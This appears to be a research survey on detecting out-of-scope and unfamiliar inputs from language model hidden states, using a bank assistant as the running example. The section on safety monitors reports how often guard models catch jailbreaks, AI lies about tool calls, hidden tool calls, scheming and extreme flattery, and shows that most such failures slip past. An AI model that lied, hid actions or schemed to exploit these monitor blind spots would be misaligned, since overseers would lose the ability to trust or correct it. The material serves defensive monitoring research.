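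Fine-tuning can also teach the model to reject requests directly. Zaera, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing*, used a small encoder, DistilBERT, to sort requests into intents. They scored each request by how poorly a set of learned typical vectors reconstructed its DistilBERT vector. Requests with high scores went to Llama 3.1-8B, which either picked one of the encoder's three most likely intents or rejected the request. To train Llama without out-of-scope examples, they gave it familiar requests with only three wrong intents to choose from and made rejection the correct answer.

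Zaera and colleagues tested the system on 6,492 real customer messages with 42 intents. When every message went to Llama, fine-tuning raised the share of out-of-scope messages that Llama caught from 40.3% to 69.8%. About half of its rejections were correct both before and after. Accuracy on in-scope messages rose from 76.8% to 85.6%, but on three public chatbot collections it stayed the same or fell, including a drop of six percentage points for a mattress retailer. The losses tended to be larger where the encoder was weaker, plausibly because the right intent was more often missing from the three candidates and the model had learned to reject such requests. The researchers apply their distance-like score to the encoder and use only the answers from Llama, so their results don't show whether fine-tuning also separated familiar from unfamiliar requests in Llama's hidden states.

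## What instruction tuning does to the separation

Most assistants run on a model trained to follow requests. The developer starts with a base model, which has only learned to predict the next token, and trains it further on requests paired with good replies. The requests cover translation, code, medical advice and much else. Usually the developer then trains the model on human judgements about which of two replies is better.

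Task fine-tuning pushes the user's own classes apart, which makes new topics easier to detect but text from other domains harder to detect. Neither effect carries over directly to instruction tuning, because its training data has no labels for the bank's intents and its loss has no term that separates transfers from lost cards.

Instruction tuning changes the hidden states of requests, even though the loss typically counts only the tokens of the reply. The reply tokens attend to the request's hidden states, so each update also adjusts how the model computes them.

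### No direct comparison exists

No published study appears to have scored the base and instruction-tuned versions of one model on the same familiar and unfamiliar texts. *Text-ADBench* covers three families of open models, but the models that supply its vectors (Llama-2-7B-chat, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2) are all instruction-tuned, as are those in its prompting experiment.

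Comparing Liu and colleagues' results on base LLaMA models with Barkley and colleagues' results on apparently instruction-tuned Qwen3 models doesn't isolate the effect of instruction tuning either, because the studies also differ in model family, pooling and test set.

### What the training could change

Instruction tuning could help the bank by reducing the variation in hidden states that comes from phrasing. Training favours hidden states that separate requests needing different replies, such as a question about a balance and one about a bill, but it does little to keep "Could you tell me my balance" and "balance?" apart, because they need the same reply. Suppose familiar requests vary in one direction with a standard deviation of 3, mostly because of phrasing, and the centre of a new intent lies 2 units from theirs. The new intent is then two-thirds of a standard deviation away. If training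 reduced the standard deviation to 1 by removing variation from phrasing, and left the centres in place, the gap would grow to two standard deviations.

Instruction tuning could also weaken the separation. The model predicts the first word of its reply from the hidden state just before the reply, so if it opens most of its replies to customers with "I can help", the last-token vectors of different intents might become more alike.

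Some changes would make no difference to a detector. *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling* (2025) cites earlier work in which instruction tuning rotates a model's vector space. A rotation R moves every vector but preserves lengths and angles, so cosine distances stay the same. Mahalanobis distance also stays the same, because the covariance matrix rotates with the vectors:

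(Rz − Rμ)ᵀ (RΣRᵀ)⁻¹ (Rz − Rμ) = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

Shrinking all vectors by the same factor would also leave both rankings unchanged. *Know Thy Reasoner* (2026) found that instruction-tuned models generate responses that lie closer together than those of base models. For Qwen, the typical distance from the centre of a group of responses fell from 0.35 to 0.24. That result concerns the text that models write, so it doesn't show that the vectors of incoming texts also contract.

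### How the vectors differ between base and tuned models

In *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, Wolfram and Schein (2025) compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Google's Gemma-2-9B. At each layer, they took the last token's hidden state for each text in a collection and found the text's ten nearest neighbours by cosine distance. They then measured the fraction of these neighbours that two layers shared. For example, if seven of a text's ten neighbours are the same at layer 20 of both models, the overlap for that text is 0.7.

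On web text, the two versions had similar neighbours at corresponding layers throughout the model. On prompts designed to test instruction following, they shared far fewer neighbours in the later layers. A customer's request resembles an instruction more than a web page, and most detectors use a late layer, so the choice of version could matter for a detector in a bank assistant. It should matter less for a detector whose reference set is news or film reviews.

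The overlap can't show which version detects better, because a text's neighbours can differ between two models while its distance from them stays the same, and vice versa.

Evidence is mixed on whether instruction tuning increases or reduces the separation. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) used the silhouette score to examine how models represent texts that express emotions. A text's score is (b − a) / max(a, b), where a is its average distance to its own group and b is its average distance to the nearest other group. Values near 1 mean the groups are tight and separate, and values near 0 mean they overlap.

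| Llama-8B, texts grouped by | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion | 0.044 | 0.091 |
| The set of test texts they came from | 0.117 | 0.066 |

In the base model, the texts clustered more by source than by emotion, and instruction tuning reversed this. If the same happened with a bank's requests, new intents would become easier to detect and text from other sources would become harder to detect, much as with task fine-tuning. However, all four scores are close to 0, so the groups overlap heavily in both versions. In Gemma-9B, the emotion score instead fell after instruction tuning, from 0.089 to 0.038.

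*Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis* likewise found more scattered structures in base models for some tasks but not others. It concludes that the effect depends on the task, the architecture and the details of the tuning. A result for one model family would therefore be weak evidence about another.

### Checking the intent that the model predicts

Arora, Jain and Merugu (2024), in *Intent Detection in the Age of LLMs*, used the hidden states of an instruction-tuned Mistral-7B to reject out-of-scope requests without any further training. They had found that models asked to sort requests by prompt were worse at rejecting strays when the list of intents was longer or each intent was broader. Their method therefore takes the decision to reject out of the prompt:

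1. Prompt the model to choose one of the supported intents, without the option of rejecting the request.
2. Take the hidden state of the last prompt token for the request, and compute its cosine similarity to the stored state of every training example of the chosen intent.
3. Average these similarities and reject the request if the average is too low.

The comparison method was the usual prompt, which does allow the model to reject a query. Both methods used real customer queries to three chatbots, run by a mattress retailer (SOFMattress), a fitness supplement seller (Curekart) and an online gaming service (PowerPlay11).

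| Chatbot | Method | Overall accuracy | In-scope accuracy | Out-of-scope queries caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOFMattress | Prompt only | 0.705 | 0.842 | 46.5% |
| | Hidden-state check | 0.748 | 0.767 | 71.5% |
| Curekart | Prompt only | 0.601 | 0.863 | 37.6% |
| | Hidden-state check | 0.761 | 0.736 | 78.2% |
| PowerPlay11 | Prompt only | 0.357 | 0.689 | 20.5% |
| | Hidden-state check | 0.780 | 0.411 | 95.0% |

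The check caught many more out-of-scope queries on all three chatbots, but it also made more mistakes on legitimate ones. Its accuracy of 0.780 on PowerPlay11 is less impressive than it looks, because it mishandled most legitimate queries. The accuracies imply that about 68% of the test queries were out of scope, so rejecting every query would score about 0.68.

The gains on the other two chatbots are more useful. Mistral-7B with the check nearly matched the F1 score of the much larger Mistral Large with a prompt on SOFMattress (0.751 against 0.767) and Curekart (0.766 against 0.779). The check added about 300 milliseconds per request on one older graphics card. Arora and colleagues don't explain how they set the threshold, and if they tuned it on the test queries, the gains are overstated. They note that a developer could choose a threshold that limits the loss on legitimate requests, which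 would also limit how many out-of-scope requests the check catches.

Averaging the similarities has a side effect. If every vector is rescaled to length one and m is the mean of an intent's training vectors, then

average similarity = ‖m‖ · cos(z, m)

An intent whose examples point in many directions has a short mean vector m. Suppose ‖m‖ is 0.9 for "report a lost card" and 0.6 for "general account help". The highest possible score is then 0.9 for the first intent and 0.6 for the second, reached when a request points exactly along that intent's mean. A single threshold of 0.7 would reject every request that the model assigns to the second intent. A separate threshold for each intent would avoid this, but it needs enough examples of each.

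These results show that an instruction-tuned model's hidden states contain a usable signal about scope. Arora and colleagues didn't run the same check on the base version of Mistral-7B, so instruction tuning may have strengthened the signal, weakened it or left it unchanged. A base model would probably be worse at the first step, predicting intents, so a fair comparison would need the same predicted intents for both models.

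### Chat templates

An instruction-tuned model normally receives each message inside a chat template, which marks the start and end of the user's turn and the start of the model's reply. If a detector reuses the assistant's hidden states, those states are computed from the text inside this template. Most detection experiments seem to use plain text, and Barkley and colleagues don't mention a template.

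With last-token pooling, a chat template has the same advantage as the template that Liu and colleagues use for fine-tuning, since every text ends in the same token. That token also comes just before the reply, where the model needs information about what the customer wants. With mean pooling, the template can do harm by making the average depend more on text length, unless the detector leaves out the template's tokens. Ten template tokens would make up half of the average for a ten-token request but only about 2% for a 400-token post.

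The closest experiments concern instructions placed before a text in embedding models, which are trained to produce text vectors. *Your Prompt Should Do More* (2026) measured how far such instructions move the vectors of a Qwen embedding model with 0.6 billion weights. Instructions that moved the vectors less tended to give better search results. On a set of exam questions, most instructions written for search didn't bring a question closer to its answer, and at the top of the ranking they did no better than unrelated ones. On Tatoeba, a collection of translated sentences, the relevant instructions were almost completely separated from the rest.

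Other work suggests that the right prompt can help embeddings separate texts by a chosen property. In *One Embedder, Any Task* (2022), putting an instruction before each text made an instruction-trained embedding model place texts with the same sentiment closer together and texts with opposite sentiments farther apart. In *Instruction Embedding* (2024), a prompt brought requests for the same task closer together and moved requests for different tasks farther apart, in embedding models that had also been fine-tuned. Both findings come from two-dimensional plots, so they are weak evidence about distances between the full vectors.

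It's unclear whether any of this applies to the ordinary hidden states of a chat model. The reference texts and the new texts need to be wrapped identically, because otherwise the template moves every new text away from the reference set.

### Training for text embedding

Embedding training optimizes the vectors directly, while instruction tuning changes them only as a side effect of training for better replies. *Text-ADBench* used the LLM2Vec versions of the three instruction-tuned models. LLM2Vec is a method for turning decoder-only models into embedding models. It lets each token attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones and trains the model to predict masked tokens. An optional unsupervised contrastive stage then pulls together two slightly different vectors of the same text and pushes the vectors of other texts away. Supervised contrastive training does the same with labelled pairs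 of related texts.

The table gives the average AUROC over the benchmark's 12 test sets and ten detectors:

| Model and pooling | Masked tokens only | Unsupervised contrastive | Supervised contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, final token | 0.607 | 0.798 | 0.808 |
| Llama 2, mean | 0.627 | 0.739 | 0.780 |
| Llama 3, final token | 0.756 | 0.683 | 0.792 |
| Llama 3, mean | 0.711 | 0.713 | 0.808 |
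| Mistral, final token | 0.762 | 0.763 | 0.793 |
| Mistral, mean | 0.714 | 0.691 | 0.763 |

Supervised contrastive training gave the best average in every row. The unsupervised stage helped Llama 2 a great deal but barely helped the other two models. Some individual results still got worse. With Mistral's final token, the AUROC for the held-out "for sale" newsgroup fell from 0.720 after masked-token training to 0.531 after supervised contrastive training. Training that pulls related texts together evidently doesn't preserve every distinction a detector might need.

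The benchmark doesn't include the instruction-tuned models as they were before LLM2Vec, or their base versions, so it can't show how much the first stage changed the vectors or whether embedding training helps more than instruction tuning. Labelled contrastive training does have a measured benefit on these tests, while no benefit from instruction tuning has been measured so far.

### An experiment that would decide

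Alibaba has released base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3 at several sizes, and embedding versions with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion weights. A researcher could run all three versions of the 0.6B and 4B models on the same texts, with the same layers, pooling rules and distances, without training anything.

The near-OOD tests could split the intents of CLINC150's banking and travel domains and of Banking77 into familiar and unfamiliar halves. The far-OOD test could compare 20 Newsgroups with IMDB, whose texts are similar in length. Machine-written paraphrases of familiar Banking77 requests would test for false alarms caused by wording. The tests should give each model the texts with and without its chat template, since a difference that appears only with the template would come from the input format as much as from the training.

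The possible effects of instruction tuning lead to different predictions:

| Effect on the vectors | New intents | Text from another domain | Familiar requests, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests group by the reply they need | Easier to detect | Same or harder | Fewer false alarms |
| States converge because replies open alike | Harder to detect | Little change | Fewer false alarms |
| Rotation or even shrinking | No change | No change | No change |

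With so few queries per domain, a small difference in AUROC on a single split could be noise. The researcher could instead draw 20 random halves of the intents, compute the difference between the base and instruction-tuned versions on each half, and report the average and the spread. Testing a middle layer as well as a late one would show whether the late-layer changes in Gemma-2-9B also affect detection. If the two versions differed by less than about 0.01 AUROC on average, the bank could use the hidden states of whichever model already runs its assistant.

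## What a high distance says about the model's answer

A high distance means that a question is unlike the ones in a bank's reference set, not that the model would answer it wrongly. "Who was the first American in space?" is far from any collection of banking requests, yet most current models will correctly answer Alan Shepard. A model that doesn't know the bank's cut-off time may well give the wrong day for "If I send money to Germany on Friday afternoon, when will it arrive?", even though that question resembles many past requests.

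If a classifier can only choose among 77 banking intents, any answer it gives to a question about space travel is wrong, so a detector of unfamiliar text also detects its errors. A general model that writes free text isn't limited to a fixed set of answers, so it may answer unfamiliar questions correctly.

Distance helps predict errors only if the model does worse on unfamiliar questions, which a developer has to measure for each model and service. Suppose 100 of 1,000 questions are unfamiliar and the model answers 90% of both the familiar and the unfamiliar ones correctly. The model then gets 100 questions wrong in total. A perfect detector of unfamiliar text flags 10 of these, along with 90 questions that the model gets right. Flagging 100 questions at random would also catch 10 errors on average.

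### The argument that detectors measure the wrong thing

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, criticise detectors built on classifiers trained only on the familiar classes. Distance methods measure how far an input's vector is from the training vectors, and output-based methods measure how unsure the classifier is about which known class to pick. Neither directly measures whether the input comes from a different distribution than the training data. A classifier trained to tell cars from trucks may confidently label a dog as a truck if the dog has the features the classifier uses to distinguish trucks from cars.

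Distance fails if the vectors don't contain the relevant difference. Li, Lu and colleagues trained a small image network on airplanes, cats and trucks, which it classified with 95% accuracy. When they tested it on dogs, Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.537, because the dogs' vectors almost entirely overlapped with the cats'.

For larger networks, they trained a linear classifier on the vectors of familiar and unfamiliar images, and treated its remaining error as the lowest that any distance method could reach. This assumption is slightly too strong, because distance from the centre can separate a group from another that surrounds it, which a linear classifier can't do.

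Distance can also fail when the vectors contain the difference between familiar and unfamiliar inputs but most of their directions are irrelevant to it. For each set of unfamiliar images, the researchers kept between 32 and 256 directions, choosing the number that gave the highest AUROC. This raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than ten percentage points on average. But the best directions for one unfamiliar set made detection worse on others, so a developer can't choose them without knowing which unfamiliar inputs the model will receive.

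Larger models reduced both problems but did not remove them. Even the largest of 12 image models, pretrained on internet-scale data, had an error of over 5% in the linear test on a hard set of new classes.

### How far the argument applies to a frozen language model

The dogs-and-cats example is weak evidence about a frozen language model. The image network's training did not require it to learn what separates dogs from cats, whereas next-token training rewards a model for distinguishing almost any kinds of text. Li, Lu and colleagues themselves found that detection improved sharply when a model's pretraining included images like the unfamiliar ones. Similarly, pretraining on much of the web includes text like most questions a customer might type. This fits the results of Uppaal and colleagues, whose RoBERTa separated whole collections almost perfectly until they fine-tuned it on the reference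 classes.

A frozen model's vectors don't indicate which differences matter to the bank, so the problem of irrelevant directions applies fully. This would explain why Mahalanobis distance on Banking77 detected paraphrases more easily than new intents.

Describing the familiar data better doesn't necessarily improve detection. When Li, Lu and colleagues gradually replaced the covariance matrix in Mahalanobis distance with one that treats all directions alike, the method described familiar images less accurately but detected new classes steadily better. Ganguly and colleagues found the opposite with safe and toxic texts, where Mahalanobis distance clearly beat Euclidean distance. Which distance works better depends on where the unfamiliar examples lie, and the reference set contains no information about that.

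The critique's language experiment provides little evidence about frozen models. It used a BART model fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and tested only output-based scores. At the usual threshold, these scores accepted at least 95% of the pairs from SNLI, a collection based on image captions. But SNLI has the same three labels as the training data, so BART may well have classified many of these pairs correctly, and by Zhou and colleagues' definition they aren't out-of-distribution.

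### When the service has a defined scope

A bank may want its assistant to decline questions about space travel, medicine or tax law because the bank doesn't want to be responsible for the answers or pay to generate them. For such a service, answering an out-of-scope question is a failure even if the answer is correct, so the detector should flag it.

This reply answers the objection that unfamiliar questions may be easy for the model. It doesn't answer the objection about irrelevant directions, because a service's scope depends on what customers want, while distance also depends on how they write. If the bank launches a student loan, questions about it are in scope from the first day but may be far from every past request. A request for help hiding income from the tax office is close to ordinary account questions, but the bank would want to reject it.

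The mix of past questions also matters. Li, Lu and colleagues give the example of a collection with 1,000 breeds of dogs and 10 breeds of cats. If a model of this collection gives dogs and cats equal probability overall, each dog breed is about 100 times less likely than each cat breed, so a detector based on probability would rate every dog as more unusual than every cat. That makes no sense if the aim is to find animals that are neither. Similarly, rare but legitimate banking requests can look unfamiliar next to thousands of questions about transfers. A bank could reduce this effect by including enough examples of each supported intent in the reference set, instead of sampling its logs at random.

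### Scoring the prompt before the model replies

Barkley and colleagues propose using the detector to screen requests before the model replies. A language model first processes the whole prompt, a stage called prefill, and then generates a reply one token at a time. The detector can score the hidden states from prefill and either reject the request or send it to a fallback system. With ReSCOPED, this check delays a reply from Qwen3-4B by only about 5.4 milliseconds.

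Barkley and colleagues also score the prompt at every token, using the average of the hidden states so far. The detector compares each score with a threshold that 99% of complete familiar requests fall below. In their example of two CLINC150 queries, the familiar query's score dropped below the threshold as more words came in, while the out-of-scope query's score stayed above it for most of the query. A gate that acted on the first few tokens, when scores are unstable, could reject legitimate requests.

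One could set a separate threshold for each prefix length, using the openings of the reference texts. Even then, early scoring would save little on a one-line request. The hardware usually processes all the tokens of a short prompt together, so the early scores arrive at about the same time as the final one. The detector also uses a layer near the top, so the model has finished nearly all of prefill by the time it can compute a score, and the saving comes from not generating a reply.

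Prefix scores could be more useful for long prompts or for monitoring a reply as the model writes it. Ganguly and colleagues tested this kind of monitoring with their harmful-text filter, which uses separate embedding models. Checking the reply every 20 tokens added 1.5% to the running time on 500 prompts and 6% on 5,000.

Two example queries are too few to estimate how often the gate would make mistakes at each length. Barkley and colleagues also don't test whether Qwen3-4B would have answered the rejected queries wrongly, so their results support using the gate to check whether a query is in scope, but not whether the model's answer is accurate.

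### Adding distance to a safety monitor

Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, tested whether distance helps to catch kinds of harmful behaviour that a monitor's training didn't cover. They started with a guard model, a classifier that estimates whether a conversation is unsafe. Existing guard models have trained on most known failures, so the researchers trained their own on about 85,000 labelled conversations that exclude seven kinds of failure. These include jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safety training), lies about whether a tool call succeeded, and extreme flattery.

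The distance score is Mahalanobis distance on last-token vectors, with the safe training conversations as the reference set. The combined score is

S = S_guard + λ · S_distance

They chose the largest λ that didn't reduce the share of familiar unsafe conversations caught, so no example of the seven excluded failures influenced the choice. The threshold flags 1% of familiar safe conversations. The table gives the share of unsafe conversations caught with Google's Gemma 2 9B, using distances from either the frozen pretrained model or the fine-tuned guard model.

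| Unsafe conversations | Guard alone | With frozen-model distance | With guard-model distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar kinds | 90.8% | 90.8% | 91.3% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 50.0% | 64.7% |
| Lies about tool calls | 0.6% | 0.6% | 2.7% |
| Hidden tool calls | 2.8% | 1.8% | 8.5% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 37.3% | 47.7% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 51.1% | 53.8% |
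| Controlling replies | 82.7% | 83.8% | 87.8% |
| Average of the seven unfamiliar kinds | 31.3% | 32.1% | 38.1% |

Feng and colleagues report an improvement from 38.8% to 44.8%, but these averages include the familiar kinds. Over the seven unfamiliar kinds alone, distance in the guard model raises the share caught from 31.3% to 38.1%. Distance in the frozen model adds less than one point, and changing the pooling rule makes little difference. The useful distances here came from a model fine-tuned to separate safe from unsafe conversations. The frozen model's vectors presumably vary with many things unrelated to safety.

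Adding a perplexity score, which measures how poorly a model trained on safe conversations predicts the tokens of a new one, raised the average over the seven kinds slightly further, to 39.2%. With Qwen2.5, a guard model of 1.5 billion weights combined with both scores did about as well as a guard model of 32 billion weights alone (36.7% against 36.0%, including the familiar kinds). Distance can therefore improve a small monitor with little extra computation. But no combination caught more than a tenth of the tool-call lies, hidden tool calls or insecure code with Gemma 2 9B. If an assistant falsely claims that a payment succeeded, the conversation may look like one in which the payment did succeed.

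The test with harmless conversations shows most clearly that unfamiliar text doesn't always lead to a wrong answer. The guard model alone flagged none of 500 safe conversations machine-translated into Swahili, but with the guard-model distance it flagged 98.4%. The 1% false-alarm rate therefore holds only for safe conversations like those in the reference set.

Adding 20 Swahili conversations to the data used to compute the distance score cut the false alarms to 7.6% without reducing the share of unsafe conversations caught. The fix is easy once someone notices the problem, but the bank would have to review flagged conversations regularly and repeat the fix for each new kind of harmless text.

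Ganguly and colleagues also treat unfamiliar prompts as potentially harmful, and their results vary similarly. One version of their filter, fitted to about 40,000 safe prompts, reached an AUROC of 0.958 on AdvBench, a set of openly harmful requests. The same version reached only 0.580 on XSTest, where harmful prompts are worded much like harmless ones.

### Detecting wrong answers without a reference set

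*From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Pourreza and colleagues, 2026) adapts two scores from image classification to predict whether a model's answer is wrong. It treats the model as a classifier whose classes are the tokens in its vocabulary, so each generated token is a classification. The scores measure a hidden state's position relative to the model's output layer instead of its distance from a set of reference texts.

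The output layer has a weight vector w for each token, and the model prefers the token with the highest value of w · z, where z is the hidden state. In a model without bias terms, the distance from z to the point where token b would overtake the preferred token a is

D = (w_a − w_b) · z / ‖w_a − w_b‖

Suppose the weight vector is (2, 0) for "Monday" and (0, 1) for "Tuesday". A hidden state of (1, 1) gives "Monday" a value of 2 and "Tuesday" a value of 1, so the distance D is 1/√5, or about 0.45. A hidden state of (3, 1) gives values of 6 and 1, so D is about 2.24. The model is closer to changing its answer in the first case. The fDBD score divides D by the hidden state's distance from a central point, then averages the result over likely alternative tokens and over all tokens of the answer. A low score suggests an error in the answer.

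The researchers compared this with ten existing methods, including perplexity and methods that generate several answers and check whether they agree. The table gives AUROCs for separating wrong answers from correct ones on commonsense questions (CSQA) and two sets of math problems (GSM8K and AQuA).

| Model | Questions | Perplexity | Best existing method | fDBD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | CSQA | 0.632 | 0.660 | 0.692 |
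| | GSM8K | 0.696 | 0.743 | 0.764 |
| | AQuA | 0.729 | 0.729 | 0.762 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | CSQA | 0.619 | 0.680 | 0.725 |
| | GSM8K | 0.715 | 0.762 | 0.772 |
| | AQuA | 0.717 | 0.742 | 0.782 |

The fDBD score does best in every row, but the gains are between 0.01 and 0.05, and AQuA has only 254 questions. Computing it adds less than 1 millisecond to the roughly 32 that the Llama model needs per token. An AUROC near 0.75 still means that a score misorders about one in four pairs of a wrong and a correct answer.

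One experiment comes close to testing whether a reference set helps to find errors. It uses the other score, NCI, which measures how closely the direction from a central point to the hidden state matches that of the preferred token's weight vector. Liu, Pourreza and colleagues tested two central points on CSQA with the Llama model. The average hidden state from CSQA's training questions gave an AUROC of 0.628, about the same as perplexity, and a point derived from the output layer alone gave 0.661. The familiar questions therefore didn't help to find wrong answers here, although this tests only their average, on one model and one dataset.

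Both scores need the generated answer, so they can't replace a gate that acts before the reply. They could run once the answer is generated, to catch errors on familiar questions that the gate lets through. But their advantage can shrink when answers are only a few tokens long, as in TriviaQA, and many replies from a bank assistant, such as a date or an amount, are about that short.
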